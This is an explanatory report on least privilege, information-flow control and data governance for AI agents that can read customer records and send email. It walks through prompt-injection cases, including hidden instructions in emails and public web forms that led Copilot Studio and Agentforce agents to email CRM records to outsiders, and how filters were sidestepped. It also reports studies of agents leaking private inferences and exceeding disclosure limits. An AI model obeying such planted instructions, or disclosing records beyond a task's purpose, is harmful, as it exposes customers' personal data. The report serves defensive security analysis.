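# Least privilege and data governance for AI agents that read customer records and send email

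## The agent, its two permissions and the rules that bind it

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. Businesses connect agents to their systems so that staff don't have to handle every step of routine work, such as answering customers or updating orders. The number of available tools has grown fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. A growing share of these tools act on other systems.

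Two sets of rules apply to an agent that handles customer records. Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or person should hold only the permissions its job needs. Data governance rules are the laws and internal policies on who may use which data, for what purpose, and who may receive it. An agent with one permission to read customer records and another to send email can send any record it can read to any address it can email. It can therefore break both sets of rules while passing every ordinary permission check.

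### One ordinary ticket

A fictional retailer has 50,000 customers. Its customer relationship management (CRM) database holds each customer's name, address, phone number and order history, along with notes that staff typed after phone calls. The retailer's AI support agent reads incoming email and answers about 400 messages a day. It has a query tool, which looks up records in the CRM, and a send tool, which sends email from the retailer's support address. Both tools are easy to justify, because the agent must find an order to say where a parcel is and must send email to reply.

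An agent's language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the host, gives the model a description of each tool. When the model writes a request in the right format, known as a tool call, the host carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop until the task is done.

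Suppose a customer, Anna Weber, writes to ask why her coffee grinder has not arrived.

| Step | Tool call | What enters the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | None | The retailer's standing instructions, the two tool descriptions, Anna's message and her email address |
| The agent finds the customer | Query tool: the record that matches this email address | Anna's whole record, with home address, phone number, three years of orders and staff notes |
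| The agent finds the parcel | Query tool: delivery status of the latest order | Carrier, tracking number and expected delivery day |
| The agent replies | Send tool: a recipient, a subject and a text | Confirmation that the email went out |

The reply needs two facts, the carrier and the day. When the agent writes it, the context also contains Anna's phone number, her full purchase history and any staff notes about her. The model fills in the recipient and the text of the email, and nothing in the send tool requires the recipient to be Anna or the text to be about her. If the host keeps the same context open for the next ticket, her record stays in it while the agent writes to somebody else.

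### Least privilege and the checking of every access

The standard wording of least privilege comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder held that programs and users should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also expected fewer unintended interactions between privileged programs, and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

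In one of their examples, which resembles the retailer's case, an airline lets a reservation agent make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. The airline may still bar him from printing the whole passenger list, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Both operations use the same data, but only the first is part of his job. The retailer's support agent needs one customer's record for a typical ticket, and about 400 records, or 0.8 percent of the database, for a day's work. Giving it a query tool that returns any record on request is like letting the reservation agent print the passenger list.

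Saltzer and Schroeder paired this with a principle they named complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and the principle is also why they are wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. With an agent, the check has to happen outside the model. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of a tool call as a proposal that another component must authorise or refuse.

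Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to older software. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app. The app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an analyst can compare that list with the code. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the right permissions depend on the task. To post a comment on one issue in a software project, it needs write access to one comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context may contain text from strangers. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict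 at deployment what actions it will need to take.

The retailer can define what data its agent needs more easily than the owner of a general-purpose assistant can. Its tickets concern deliveries, returns and invoices, and a manager could list in an afternoon the CRM fields they require. But the manager cannot specify in advance which customer's record a given ticket will call for, or which address the reply should go to.

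### Purpose, amount and recipient

A read permission determines whether a program may open a record. Data governance rules also cover what happens to the contents afterwards, and they depend on the purpose of the use, the amount of data and the recipient.

Anna gave the retailer her phone number so that a courier could reach her. Purpose limitation forbids using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, so the agent should not pass her number to an insurance broker. Data minimisation allows only the personal data necessary for the purpose, so a reply about a late parcel should give the delivery day and leave out her past orders. The recipient matters just as much. The agent may tell Anna when her parcel will come, but not a former partner who asks the same question from another address, even though it would use the same tools to fetch the same fact.

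Saltzer and Schroeder saw this gap between access and later use. They defined privacy as the ability to determine whether, when and to whom information is released, then set it aside to concentrate on mechanisms. One mechanism they listed, which they described as putting strings on information, keeps control over data after a program or person has received it. Their example was a taxpayer who shows income records to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975 they knew of few computer systems that could do this, and they judged the mechanisms incomplete.

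Common permission formats still leave out most of this detail. Many online services grant programs limited access through a standard named OAuth, which expresses permissions as "scopes" such as email.send. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary scope does not specify the recipient, the limits on content or the task that justifies the message. Newer extensions let a request carry more detail, but they do not turn a task stated in plain language into a permission that a computer can enforce. The retailer can therefore allow the agent to send email with one setting, but has no equally simple way to limit it to sending Anna her own delivery date.

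### Prompt injection

Anyone who knows the support address can write to the agent, and whatever they write enters the model's context. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. For example, an attacker might send the retailer a complaint about a toaster and include a line, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to look up a named customer and email her address to an outside account. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system except through the content it processes.

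Criminals already write such emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Boero, 2026) draws on five security experts and concludes that even the best models cannot yet defend against the technique.

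The reason lies in how a language model takes in text. David C explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page, and a careless program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the contents of the field to the database separately, so that the database never treats them as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives the retailer's instructions and the toaster complaint as parts of one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token.

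Developers can mark an email as untrusted within the text the model reads, for instance by putting special characters around it or a warning before it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data in one shared space without an enforced separation between them. The proof does not limit how rare successful attacks can become, nor does it rule out systems that add the separation by other means.

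Surapani and colleagues accept that models trained to rank their operator's instructions above other text propose fewer unauthorised actions, and they recommend such training as a first filter. But an attacker can keep trying. If a model resisted 99 of every 100 planted instructions and each attempt were independent, an attacker who planted one in each of 100 emails, a quarter of the retailer's daily volume, would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

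The retailer also cannot forbid the agent to follow any instructions that arrive by email, because acting on requests such as "Please send me a copy of my invoice" is the agent's job. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an unwanted injection differs from a welcome adjustment in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Anna's request for her own invoice is acceptable on both counts, but a stranger's request for Anna's invoice would be worded in almost the same way.

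### The confused deputy

This kind of failure was known long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which gave it its name, describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

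The compiler had the right to access that file, but the user did not. Hardy concluded that the compiler served "two masters", its installer and its user, and had no way to keep the authority it got from each separate. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but found no list of forbidden names that would stay correct. The code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

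His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so can't give one to the compiler.

The retailer's agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the retailer's authority over the CRM and takes requests from anyone with an email account. When the toaster complaint triggers a lookup of Anna's record, the CRM receives a valid request from an authorised agent. The compiler wrote statistics at one point in its code and debugging output at another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. The agent's case is worse because text from the retailer and text from email senders run together in the model's context, and no line of code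 marks which of them prompted a given tool call. David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, whose owners can reduce the risk and the impact but cannot remove the flaw.

He endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an email from Anna would let the retailer's agent read her record and write to her. If a stranger sent the email, the agent couldn't read any customer's record, however cleverly the email was worded.

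### Whose authority the agent uses

That rule works only if the system can identify whom the agent is acting for. An agent can run under its own identity, with permissions that an administrator assigned, or under the identity of the person it serves. The system can also combine the two. Salesforce (2025), a large CRM vendor, explains in its guide to customer-facing agents that an agent that assists employees inside Salesforce runs as the logged-in employee, while a service agent runs as a dedicated "agent user" with its own profile and role.

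The combined form is usually an intersection, in which the agent may do only what both it and the user may do. In an example from Microsoft's documentation for Business Central, its business management software, the user may delete customers but the agent may not, so the agent cannot delete them during that user's task. The agent may read the list of items for sale but the user may not, so the agent cannot read it either. If the agent asks for human help partway through, the task continues with the permissions of whoever responds, who may not be the person who started it. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, applies an intersection when a user asks an agent for something directly, and has a separate "ambient" mode for agents that work in the background on a schedule.

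Microsoft warns in its security guidance on least privilege for agents that teams often cannot say whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture. The confusion surfaces after something has gone wrong, when logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call or whether it fell within the agent's remit. The US government has no finished guide on this question. NIST asked in a February 2026 draft how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, and its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project was still soliciting comments in November.

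The retailer cannot apply the intersection directly, because an email from outside starts each ticket, no employee is logged in, and Anna has no CRM account whose permissions the system could compare with the agent's. The agent therefore runs under its own account, which can read all 50,000 records and send email to any address. To get the effect of delegated authority, the retailer would have to have the host match each sender to a single customer record and confine the query tool to that record until the ticket closed. The host would also have to confirm that the sender is who the email claims, since anyone can forge the address in a "From" line. Salesforce advises businesses to consider which actions an agent should refuse to perform for a customer until it has verified the customer's identity.

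## Why two permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one

Suppose the retailer's agent emails Anna Weber's record to a stranger. The CRM confirms that the agent's account may read the record, and the mail system confirms that the account may send email. The CRM has no information about where the record will go, and the mail system has none about where the text came from. This is an example of a permission combination, which is two or more separately granted permissions that together allow a data flow nobody approved.

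### Access checks and flow rules

Computer scientists describe permissions with an access matrix. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains it as a table with a row for each user or running program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of allowed operations in each cell. An access check takes an actor, an action and an object, and looks up one cell.

A flow rule states which data may go to which recipient for which purpose, such as "Anna's delivery date may go to Anna to answer her question about a parcel." No cell in the matrix can hold this rule, because the CRM cell has no recipient and the mail system cell has no customer data. Denning identified this gap in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), writing that most access control mechanisms control immediate access to objects without accounting for the paths along which information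 can travel once a program holds several access rights. In the retailer's system, the path runs from the CRM into the model's context and from there into an email.

An agent that can read 50,000 customer records and email 50,000 customer addresses can send any record to any address, which makes 2.5 billion possible record-to-address pairs. The retailer approves only the 50,000 that send a customer's record to that customer's own address, or 0.002 percent of the total. Every address outside the customer base adds another 50,000 pairs, none of them approved.

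Finer permissions do not help if the retailer still sets them separately for records and for addresses. Suppose a grid has a row for each record and a column for each address. If each record may go only to its own customer, the approved pairs lie on the diagonal. To serve every customer, the retailer has to enable every row and every column, which enables every cell. It could block Anna's row, but then Anna would get no answer about her coffee grinder. In practice, some approved pairs also lie off the diagonal, since a customer who orders a gift may want the recipient to know the delivery date.

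The same limit applies to common refinements of access control, which base permissions on a person's role, on attributes such as department or time of day, or on individual tools. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), none of these takes account of the order of actions or what the agent did earlier in the session. An agent can therefore read a confidential document and then send an external message, although no single permission covers the result. The paper classes this as a failure of authorisation, which remains possible however well the model resists planted instructions. Surapani and colleagues similarly conclude that the large cloud providers' permission systems can restrict the categories of tool an agent uses but do not evaluate whether a call is safe given the reads and writes before it.

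*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it when someone combines their capabilities. The smallest example needs three capabilities, two of which jointly produce the third. For the retailer, "can read Anna's record" and "can write to a stranger" jointly produce "can disclose Anna's record to a stranger". *Runaway Reaction* (2026) treats agent skills as sets of capabilities and counts the orders in which an agent can use them. It proves that if a combination is safe, each skill in it is safe, but the reverse does not hold, because combining skills creates sequences that neither skill has alone. A reviewer who approves the query tool and the send tool separately never examines the sequence "query, then send".

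The mathematics in both papers is simple, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* describes its counterexample as intentionally minimal. *ToolGuardian* (2026) offers some experimental support. It presents a rule-based checker for tool calls and tests it with the rules linking data sources to data exits removed. The checker still classified single calls correctly, but it failed on cases where the harm came from a combination of calls.

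### The rule against writing down

This problem arose in military computing in the early 1970s, when one machine might hold both secret and unclassified files. Bell and LaPadula's model gives every file and every running program a security level. In Sandhu's account of the rules, a program may read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it. The rule on writing, known as the *-property (pronounced "star property"), stops a program from copying secrets into less secret files.

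*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) recounts the reasoning behind a rule that forbids a program to have read access to a secret file and write access to an unclassified one at the same time. A program with both could copy secret material into the unclassified file. The system would still list that file as unclassified, and so would have lost control of the secret. The rule applies whether or not the program would ever misuse its access.

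Sandhu illustrates the danger with three users. Tom lets Dick read a confidential file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick can copy the file and, as owner of the copy, let Harry read it. Even if Dick is honest, he might use a text editor that Harry wrote, and hidden code in it can make the copy and grant the access without Dick noticing. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, the copy would be as secret as the original, and Harry's programs could not open it.

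Applied literally, the same rules would stop the retailer's agent from working. Customer records are confidential and ordinary email is not, so an agent that had read Anna's record could not email anyone, including Anna, because the two levels do not distinguish her from a stranger. Real systems make exceptions through declassification, a deliberate and authorised release of data that the rules would otherwise block. Sandhu describes one form, in which secret data may reach an unclassified file only through a process that sanitises it. Bell's version of the model also exempts a program from the *-property, but only once someone has demonstrated that it will not mix information of different levels.

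### Labels that combine

Denning's model is more flexible because its security classes need not be ranked in a single order. In one of her examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Medical data may flow only to places cleared for medical data, and a combination of medical and financial data may flow only to places cleared for both. If a program computes a result from objects of classes A and B, the result has the combined class A ⊕ B, called their join. It may go to a destination of class C only if the rules allow A ⊕ B → C. Under suitable conditions, the classes form a lattice, in which any two classes have a unique lowest class above them.

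The retailer can treat each customer as a separate category. Anna's record then carries the label {Anna}, which travels with the data, and an email based on that record may go to Anna's address. If the agent has also read the record of another customer, Ben, the text it writes carries the label {Anna, Ben} and may not go to either of them. This restriction applies even if the email contains nothing about Ben, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used. If the host kept the same context open from one ticket to the next, the agent would soon be unable to email any customer.

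Denning showed that if each operation obeys the rules for information flow, any series of operations does too, provided that permission is transitive, meaning that if data may go from A to B and from B to C, it may also go from A to C. Access checks lack this property because they don't use a label that carries the data's history from one step to the next. With such a label, a check on the agent's call to the send tool can take the earlier query into account, because the label shows which records the agent has read.

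Denning also found a type of flow that rules about copying miss, which she called an implicit flow. When a program runs "if a = 0 then set b to 0" and b starts at some other value, an observer who later finds b unchanged learns that a was not 0, even though the program copied nothing. An agent can cause an implicit flow by letting a staff note influence its reply without quoting the note.

### Walls that depend on history

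In financial firms, the right to open a file can depend on which files a person has already opened. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), formalised a rule that British stock exchange regulations imposed on market analysts. The firm groups its clients into classes of competitors. A new analyst may open any oil company's file, but after opening Oil Company A's, she may not open Oil Company B's. She may still open a bank's. A separate rule stops her from copying Oil Company A's information into the bank's file, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B could read it. Sanitised data, which no longer identifies its company, may move freely.

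Brewer and Nash showed that Bell and LaPadula's fixed labels cannot fully express this policy. If one analyst falls ill and another must take over a client, the firm has to know what the replacement has already read, which fixed labels do not record.

The retailer could treat all its customers as members of one such class, so that an agent that had opened Anna's record could open no other. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, so the retailer would need 50,000. This is practical with software because the host can start a fresh context for each ticket. However, Brewer and Nash apply the restriction to the human user rather than to each program he runs, since he could otherwise open two competitors' files through two programs. The equivalent risk for an agent is memory that carries over from one ticket to the next. The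 retailer would also have to group each email address with its owner's record under the same restriction, or the agent could still send Anna's record to a stranger.

Separation of duties, an older safeguard from accounting, divides a transaction among several people so that no one person can carry out a fraud alone. For example, the clerk who orders goods may not also approve the payment. Clark and Wilson brought the idea into computer security in a 1987 comparison of commercial and military policies. Brewer and Nash report that one of Clark and Wilson's rules grants access in triples of a user, a program and the data that program may touch for that user. Being allowed to run a program that may open a file therefore does not give a user permission to reach that file. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic form of separation of duties that businesses used and that the label mechanisms in the US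 government's security criteria could not implement alone.

The retailer might divide duties in the same way by giving one agent the query tool and another the send tool. But if the reading agent passes everything it finds to the sending agent, customer data can still leave by email. Dividing duties between people works largely because a person then needs an accomplice to commit fraud. Two copies of one language model offer much less protection if both read the same planted instruction. The split is useful if a check between the two agents compares the record with the recipient.

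### Violations that no single run reveals

A monitor that follows labels through a ticket could stop the agent from emailing Anna's record to a stranger. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that any monitor that examines one run at a time must either miss another kind of violation or raise false alarms.

A compositional authorisation failure can be defined as a run, or a pair of runs, in which each action passes its own check but the actions together break a wider policy. That policy has five parts. The agent must stay within the user's task, and what it discloses may depend only on information that the purpose authorises. It must not derive output from untrusted sources in forbidden ways, must keep its disclosures within the person's consent both singly and in total, and must recheck delegated authority before using it. A monitor with enough information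 can enforce most of this policy from a single run, but enforcing the part about purpose requires comparing runs.

In one example, an assistant arranging a meeting may share when its owner is free or busy, but not why. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free, but the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is permitted on its own, but comparing them shows that the reason for the busy slot influenced the offer.

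The purpose rule requires any two runs with the same task and the same authorised view of the private data to disclose the same thing. A single run always satisfies this rule because it can't differ from itself, so a monitor that judges each run by itself raises a false alarm whenever it flags one under the rule. If such a monitor never raises false alarms, it can never flag anything under this rule, whether it is a list of rules or the best available language model.

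Something similar could happen at the retailer. Two customers' parcels are equally late, and the policy allows delivery replies to depend only on the carrier's data. A staff note records that one customer has threatened to go to the newspapers, and the agent offers only that customer a voucher. Neither email mentions the note, so a manager who read either one alone would see nothing wrong.

The theorem applies only if someone specifies which view of the private data the purpose authorises and which features of a message count as disclosure. Pandey and colleagues concede that this can take substantial human judgment. The agent must also have some freedom in what it writes. If the retailer used a fixed template that inserted only the carrier and the delivery day, the authorised facts would determine the whole message and this violation could not occur. If an agent's output varies at random,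 even comparing many runs gives only statistical evidence. Pandey and colleagues describe the underlying mathematics as classical and claim its application to agents as new. Under the theorem, a designer who wants to detect such violations has to choose between tolerating false alarms, auditing the agent offline with matched cases, and comparing runs during operation. A designer can also prevent them by generating each message from authorised data alone.

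To illustrate the result, Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models available in June 2026 to judge the scheduling example one action at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth objected in 3 trials, about as often as it objected to a harmless control. All nine blocked an obvious violation, an injected instruction to forward data outside, in every trial. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight models flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and the other flagged it in 17. Models that saw only one run lacked the information they needed, so the experiment demonstrates the theorem and does not measure the models' skill.

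Another of their experiments is closer to the retailer's everyday risk. They gave an agent built on the model Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. Every action was individually permitted, yet the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented all the failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. The tasks were synthetic and only two models were tested, so the results can't be used to predict failure rates elsewhere, but they show that the information a guard receives can matter more than how strict it is.

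Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six published guardrails and found that none compares runs. The two with the widest coverage handle seven of the eight kinds of failure that the researchers list. The researchers based this rating on the published designs and did not run the software. For the retailer, those seven matter more than the eighth, because an unchecked query followed by an unchecked email can give away the whole record, while a voucher that depends on a staff note gives away a hint.

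### Facts that no single record contains

Permitted reads can also combine to reveal something none of them reveals alone. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect, and *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls it aggregation inference. Statisticians have long faced a version of it in databases, where someone can work out one person's salary from several queries that each return only a harmless total. Surapani and colleagues caution that the standard defences, such as auditing queries or adding random noise to the answers, do not transfer directly to an agent that combines text from many tools.

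Suppose Anna's record shows a new delivery address, her order history contains a full set of basic kitchen equipment, and a staff note asks colleagues not to call her old landline. An agent could conclude that she has left her partner. If it then emails the courier to redirect a parcel and explains why, it discloses an inference that no field in the CRM contains, so a filter that searches outgoing email for copied fields would not find it.

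In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied such cases with no attacker involved. In their opening example, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant combines a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for lunch, a contact card that identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a search about non-compete clauses. The report, which goes to the user's manager, suggests that the user is looking for another job.

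One study tested six models on 1,000 synthetic cases in which no single tool result supported a sensitive conclusion, but some combination of at least two did. On average, the models completed 98.0 percent of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 percent. They averaged 20.4 out of 100 on a combined score for completion and non-disclosure, and instructions in the prompt to protect privacy raised that score by only about 3.4 points.

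The researchers designed every case so that a leak was possible, so these rates do not show how often agents leak in ordinary use. Access control offers little help here because each tool result the agent needed contained both a fact required for the task and a fragment of the sensitive conclusion. Withholding the result would have prevented the leak, but the agent could not have completed the task. A business would have to remove the fragment before the agent saw it, or check the finished message.

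*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* states that no general solution exists and recommends partial measures: limiting which sources an agent may combine, tracking which data contributed to each result, and keeping that information available for later inspection. The retailer can easily apply the first measure, because answering a question about a late parcel rarely requires staff notes.

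### Whether the combination breaks least privilege

One could argue that the retailer has obeyed least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder refer to the privileges necessary for the job, and over a year of answering customers' email the agent may need every record and every customer's address. On this view, the combination does not violate the principle, and the fault is the missing flow rule.

The agent works on one ticket at a time, so it needs less access when each permission covers a shorter period. The argument is based instead on what the agent needs over the whole deployment.

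| Period the permissions cover | Records | Customer addresses | Possible pairs | Approved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole deployment | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 50,000 |
| One day, if each ticket comes from a different customer | 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 400 |
| One ticket | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Surapani and colleagues support the narrower reading. They apply least privilege to the choice of tools, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments of each call (such as the recipient or the query), how much data comes back, and any authority passed to another agent. The retailer follows the principle in its choice of tools but violates it in the arguments it allows, since answering a delivery question never requires the power to email a stranger.

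The retailer's defenders are right that even an agent with permissions for only a single ticket can tell Anna something from her record that has no bearing on her parcel, or draw a conclusion about her that she never expected the retailer to draw. Whether it may do so depends on the purpose. Least privilege can reduce 2.5 billion possible flows to one, but the retailer still needs a flow rule to determine what that email may contain.

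### Why businesses accept the same combination in an employee

Every person on the retailer's support team probably has access to the CRM and an email account, and few managers would call that a security flaw. If the combination is dangerous in an agent, we need to explain why managers accept it in people.

Sandhu notes that the *-property in Bell and LaPadula's model applies to programs but not to their users, because "Human users are trusted not to leak information." A person with secret clearance may write an unclassified letter, since the organisation expects her to leave the secrets out. It cannot expect the same of her software, which may contain hidden code that serves someone else. An agent does the employee's work, but like other software it can be made to leak secrets. This doesn't require hidden code, because any email the agent reads could contain a planted instruction.

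Employers also have reasons to trust staff that don't apply to an agent. An employee has signed a contract, can lose her job and usually recognises that a request for a stranger's record is odd. Different employees also make different mistakes, whereas a weakness in a model affects every ticket it handles.

The contrast between staff and agents has limits, because people also leak data and fall for fraudulent emails. Organisations with much at stake have never relied on trust alone. The Chinese Wall applies to human analysts, and separation of duties began as a way to supervise human clerks. A retailer that lets every employee export the full customer list has a problem whether or not it uses an agent. Organisations may let staff both read customer records and send email out of habit as much as from a considered judgment that it is safe.

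Bell's exemption for trustworthy programs suggests that an agent could hold both permissions if someone had demonstrated that it would not misuse them. Present evidence does not demonstrate this. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an injected instruction to forward output to an unintended recipient, and it refused in all 10 trials. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The model also leaked nothing in 80 runs of the scheduling task, which puts the upper limit for that task at 3.7 percent. If that rate applied to the retailer's 400 daily emails, there would be about 15 failures a day. A larger test could lower these limits, but the result would hold only for the model and attacks tested, and the retailer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

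## How agents have disclosed customer records, with and without an attacker

Between July 2025 and September 2026, security researchers published five demonstrations in which an outsider made a commercial AI agent disclose customer or sales records. In three of them, the agent sent the records out by email, using the same two permissions that the retailer's agent holds. None of the published accounts names a company that lost data to a real attacker. Agents have also exposed customer data with no attacker involved, and at least one of those leaks affected real companies.

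Copilot Studio, in the table below, is Microsoft's product for building agents, and Agentforce is Salesforce's.

| Case | Made public | Product | How the planted text arrived | How the records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica | July 2025 | Copilot Studio | Email | Email |
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Agentforce | Public web form | Address of a web image |
| ShareLeak | April 2026 | Copilot Studio | Public web form | Email |
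| PipeLeak | April 2026 | Agentforce | Public web form | Email |
| SalesBleed | September 2026 | Agentforce | Public web form | Lookup of a domain name |

### A customer service agent that emailed out its CRM records

The consulting firm McKinsey built a customer service agent in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft showed it on its YouTube channel as a flagship example. Researchers at the security company Zenity suspected that the design was unsafe, so they built and attacked a simplified replica, as Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* recounts.

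The agent's job was to read customers' requests, look up any missing details and forward each request to the right employee. It therefore needed to send email and access customer data, which Zenity provided by connecting the replica to a Salesforce CRM. Any message that reached its inbox triggered the agent.

The attack took several emails. The researchers first got the agent to disclose the names of its tools and reference files. They then asked for the contents of one file, and a few seconds later the agent sent back all of it, about ten rows. In another email, they told the agent to fetch records with its Salesforce tool and send them to an outside address, and it complied. No employee clicked on or approved anything during the attack.

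Zenity describes the result as the loss of the entire CRM, but it reports only dozens of full records, as many as would fit in one email. At 50 records per email, an attacker would need 1,000 emails to copy the retailer's whole database. The retailer's agent normally sends that many in two and a half days, so the limit on email size would slow such an attack but not prevent it.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, paid Zenity an $8,000 reward and issued a fix on April 24, 2025, two months after the report. The same emails then stopped working. Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program that tries to recognise planted instructions and filter them out. Zenity warned that prompt injection was still possible. An attacker can reword an instruction, translate it or bury it in a harmless topic. A classifier also does not change the agent's permissions, so if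 an instruction gets past it, the agent can still read the same records and send email to the same outside addresses.

Zenity advises businesses to list the exact email addresses that may trigger an agent. This suits an agent that serves a few known colleagues, but the retailer has to accept email from 50,000 customers, and an attacker can become a customer by placing one small order.

Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming results. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes many security researchers' reports as overhyped but calls this one sobering. Microsoft's reward and fix also confirm that the flaw existed. But Zenity configured the replica itself, and its test is not evidence that anyone took data from McKinsey's agent.

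### Web forms that ended in an email

An attacker can plant text for an agent that has no inbox by entering it in a form that anyone can fill in, as long as the agent later reads the answers. Capsule Security, a start-up that sells software for checking agents' tool calls, demonstrated this on Microsoft's and Salesforce's products and published its findings on April 15, 2026.

The Microsoft flaw, ShareLeak, involved forms in SharePoint, a system for sharing documents and lists within a company. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) describes how Capsule entered text imitating a message from the agent's operator into a public comment field. Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's standing instructions. The agent then looked up customer data in its connected SharePoint lists and emailed the data through Outlook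 to an outside address. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) mentions names, postal addresses and phone numbers among the data the agent could extract. Neither article gives a number of records.

In this test, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but did not stop the data from leaving. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing content for sensitive data and blocks or reports it, did not trigger because the email was sent through a legitimate Outlook action that the system treated as authorised.

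Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 15, 2026. An agent as busy as the retailer's would have read about 20,800 messages in those 52 days. Microsoft applied the patch on its own systems, so customers had nothing to install. The press accounts do not describe the patch, so customers cannot judge whether a differently worded comment would still work.

They also disagree about whether the patch worked. Claw Times, a secondary source, reported that it did not fully prevent data theft. VentureBeat's headline can be read the same way, but the article describes a failure during Capsule's testing, when the safety mechanisms raised an alarm but did not stop the email. The article includes no test of the patched system.

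An attacker could exploit PipeLeak, the flaw in Agentforce, through a form for sales leads, which are records of potential customers. Salesforce customers can put such a form on a public website, and the answers go into the CRM. In Capsule's demonstration, the text planted in the form had no effect until an employee asked the agent to review the new lead. The agent then retrieved other leads from the CRM and emailed them to an outsider, and the employee saw no sign that data had left.

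Capsule found no limit on how much data the agent would leak. Its chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that "the agent would just continue to leak all the CRM." CSO Online reported only that the researchers showed the agent extracting multiple lead records in bulk. Neither account establishes that Capsule copied a complete database of realistic size.

Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the emailing of data to outsiders "configuration-specific", because customers could already require a person to approve the agent's emails. According to Claw Times, which credits VentureBeat, Salesforce then said it had fixed the specific scenario and made this approval the default for agents' emails. Under that default, the agent can still collect every lead and draft the email, but a person must approve it before it is sent.

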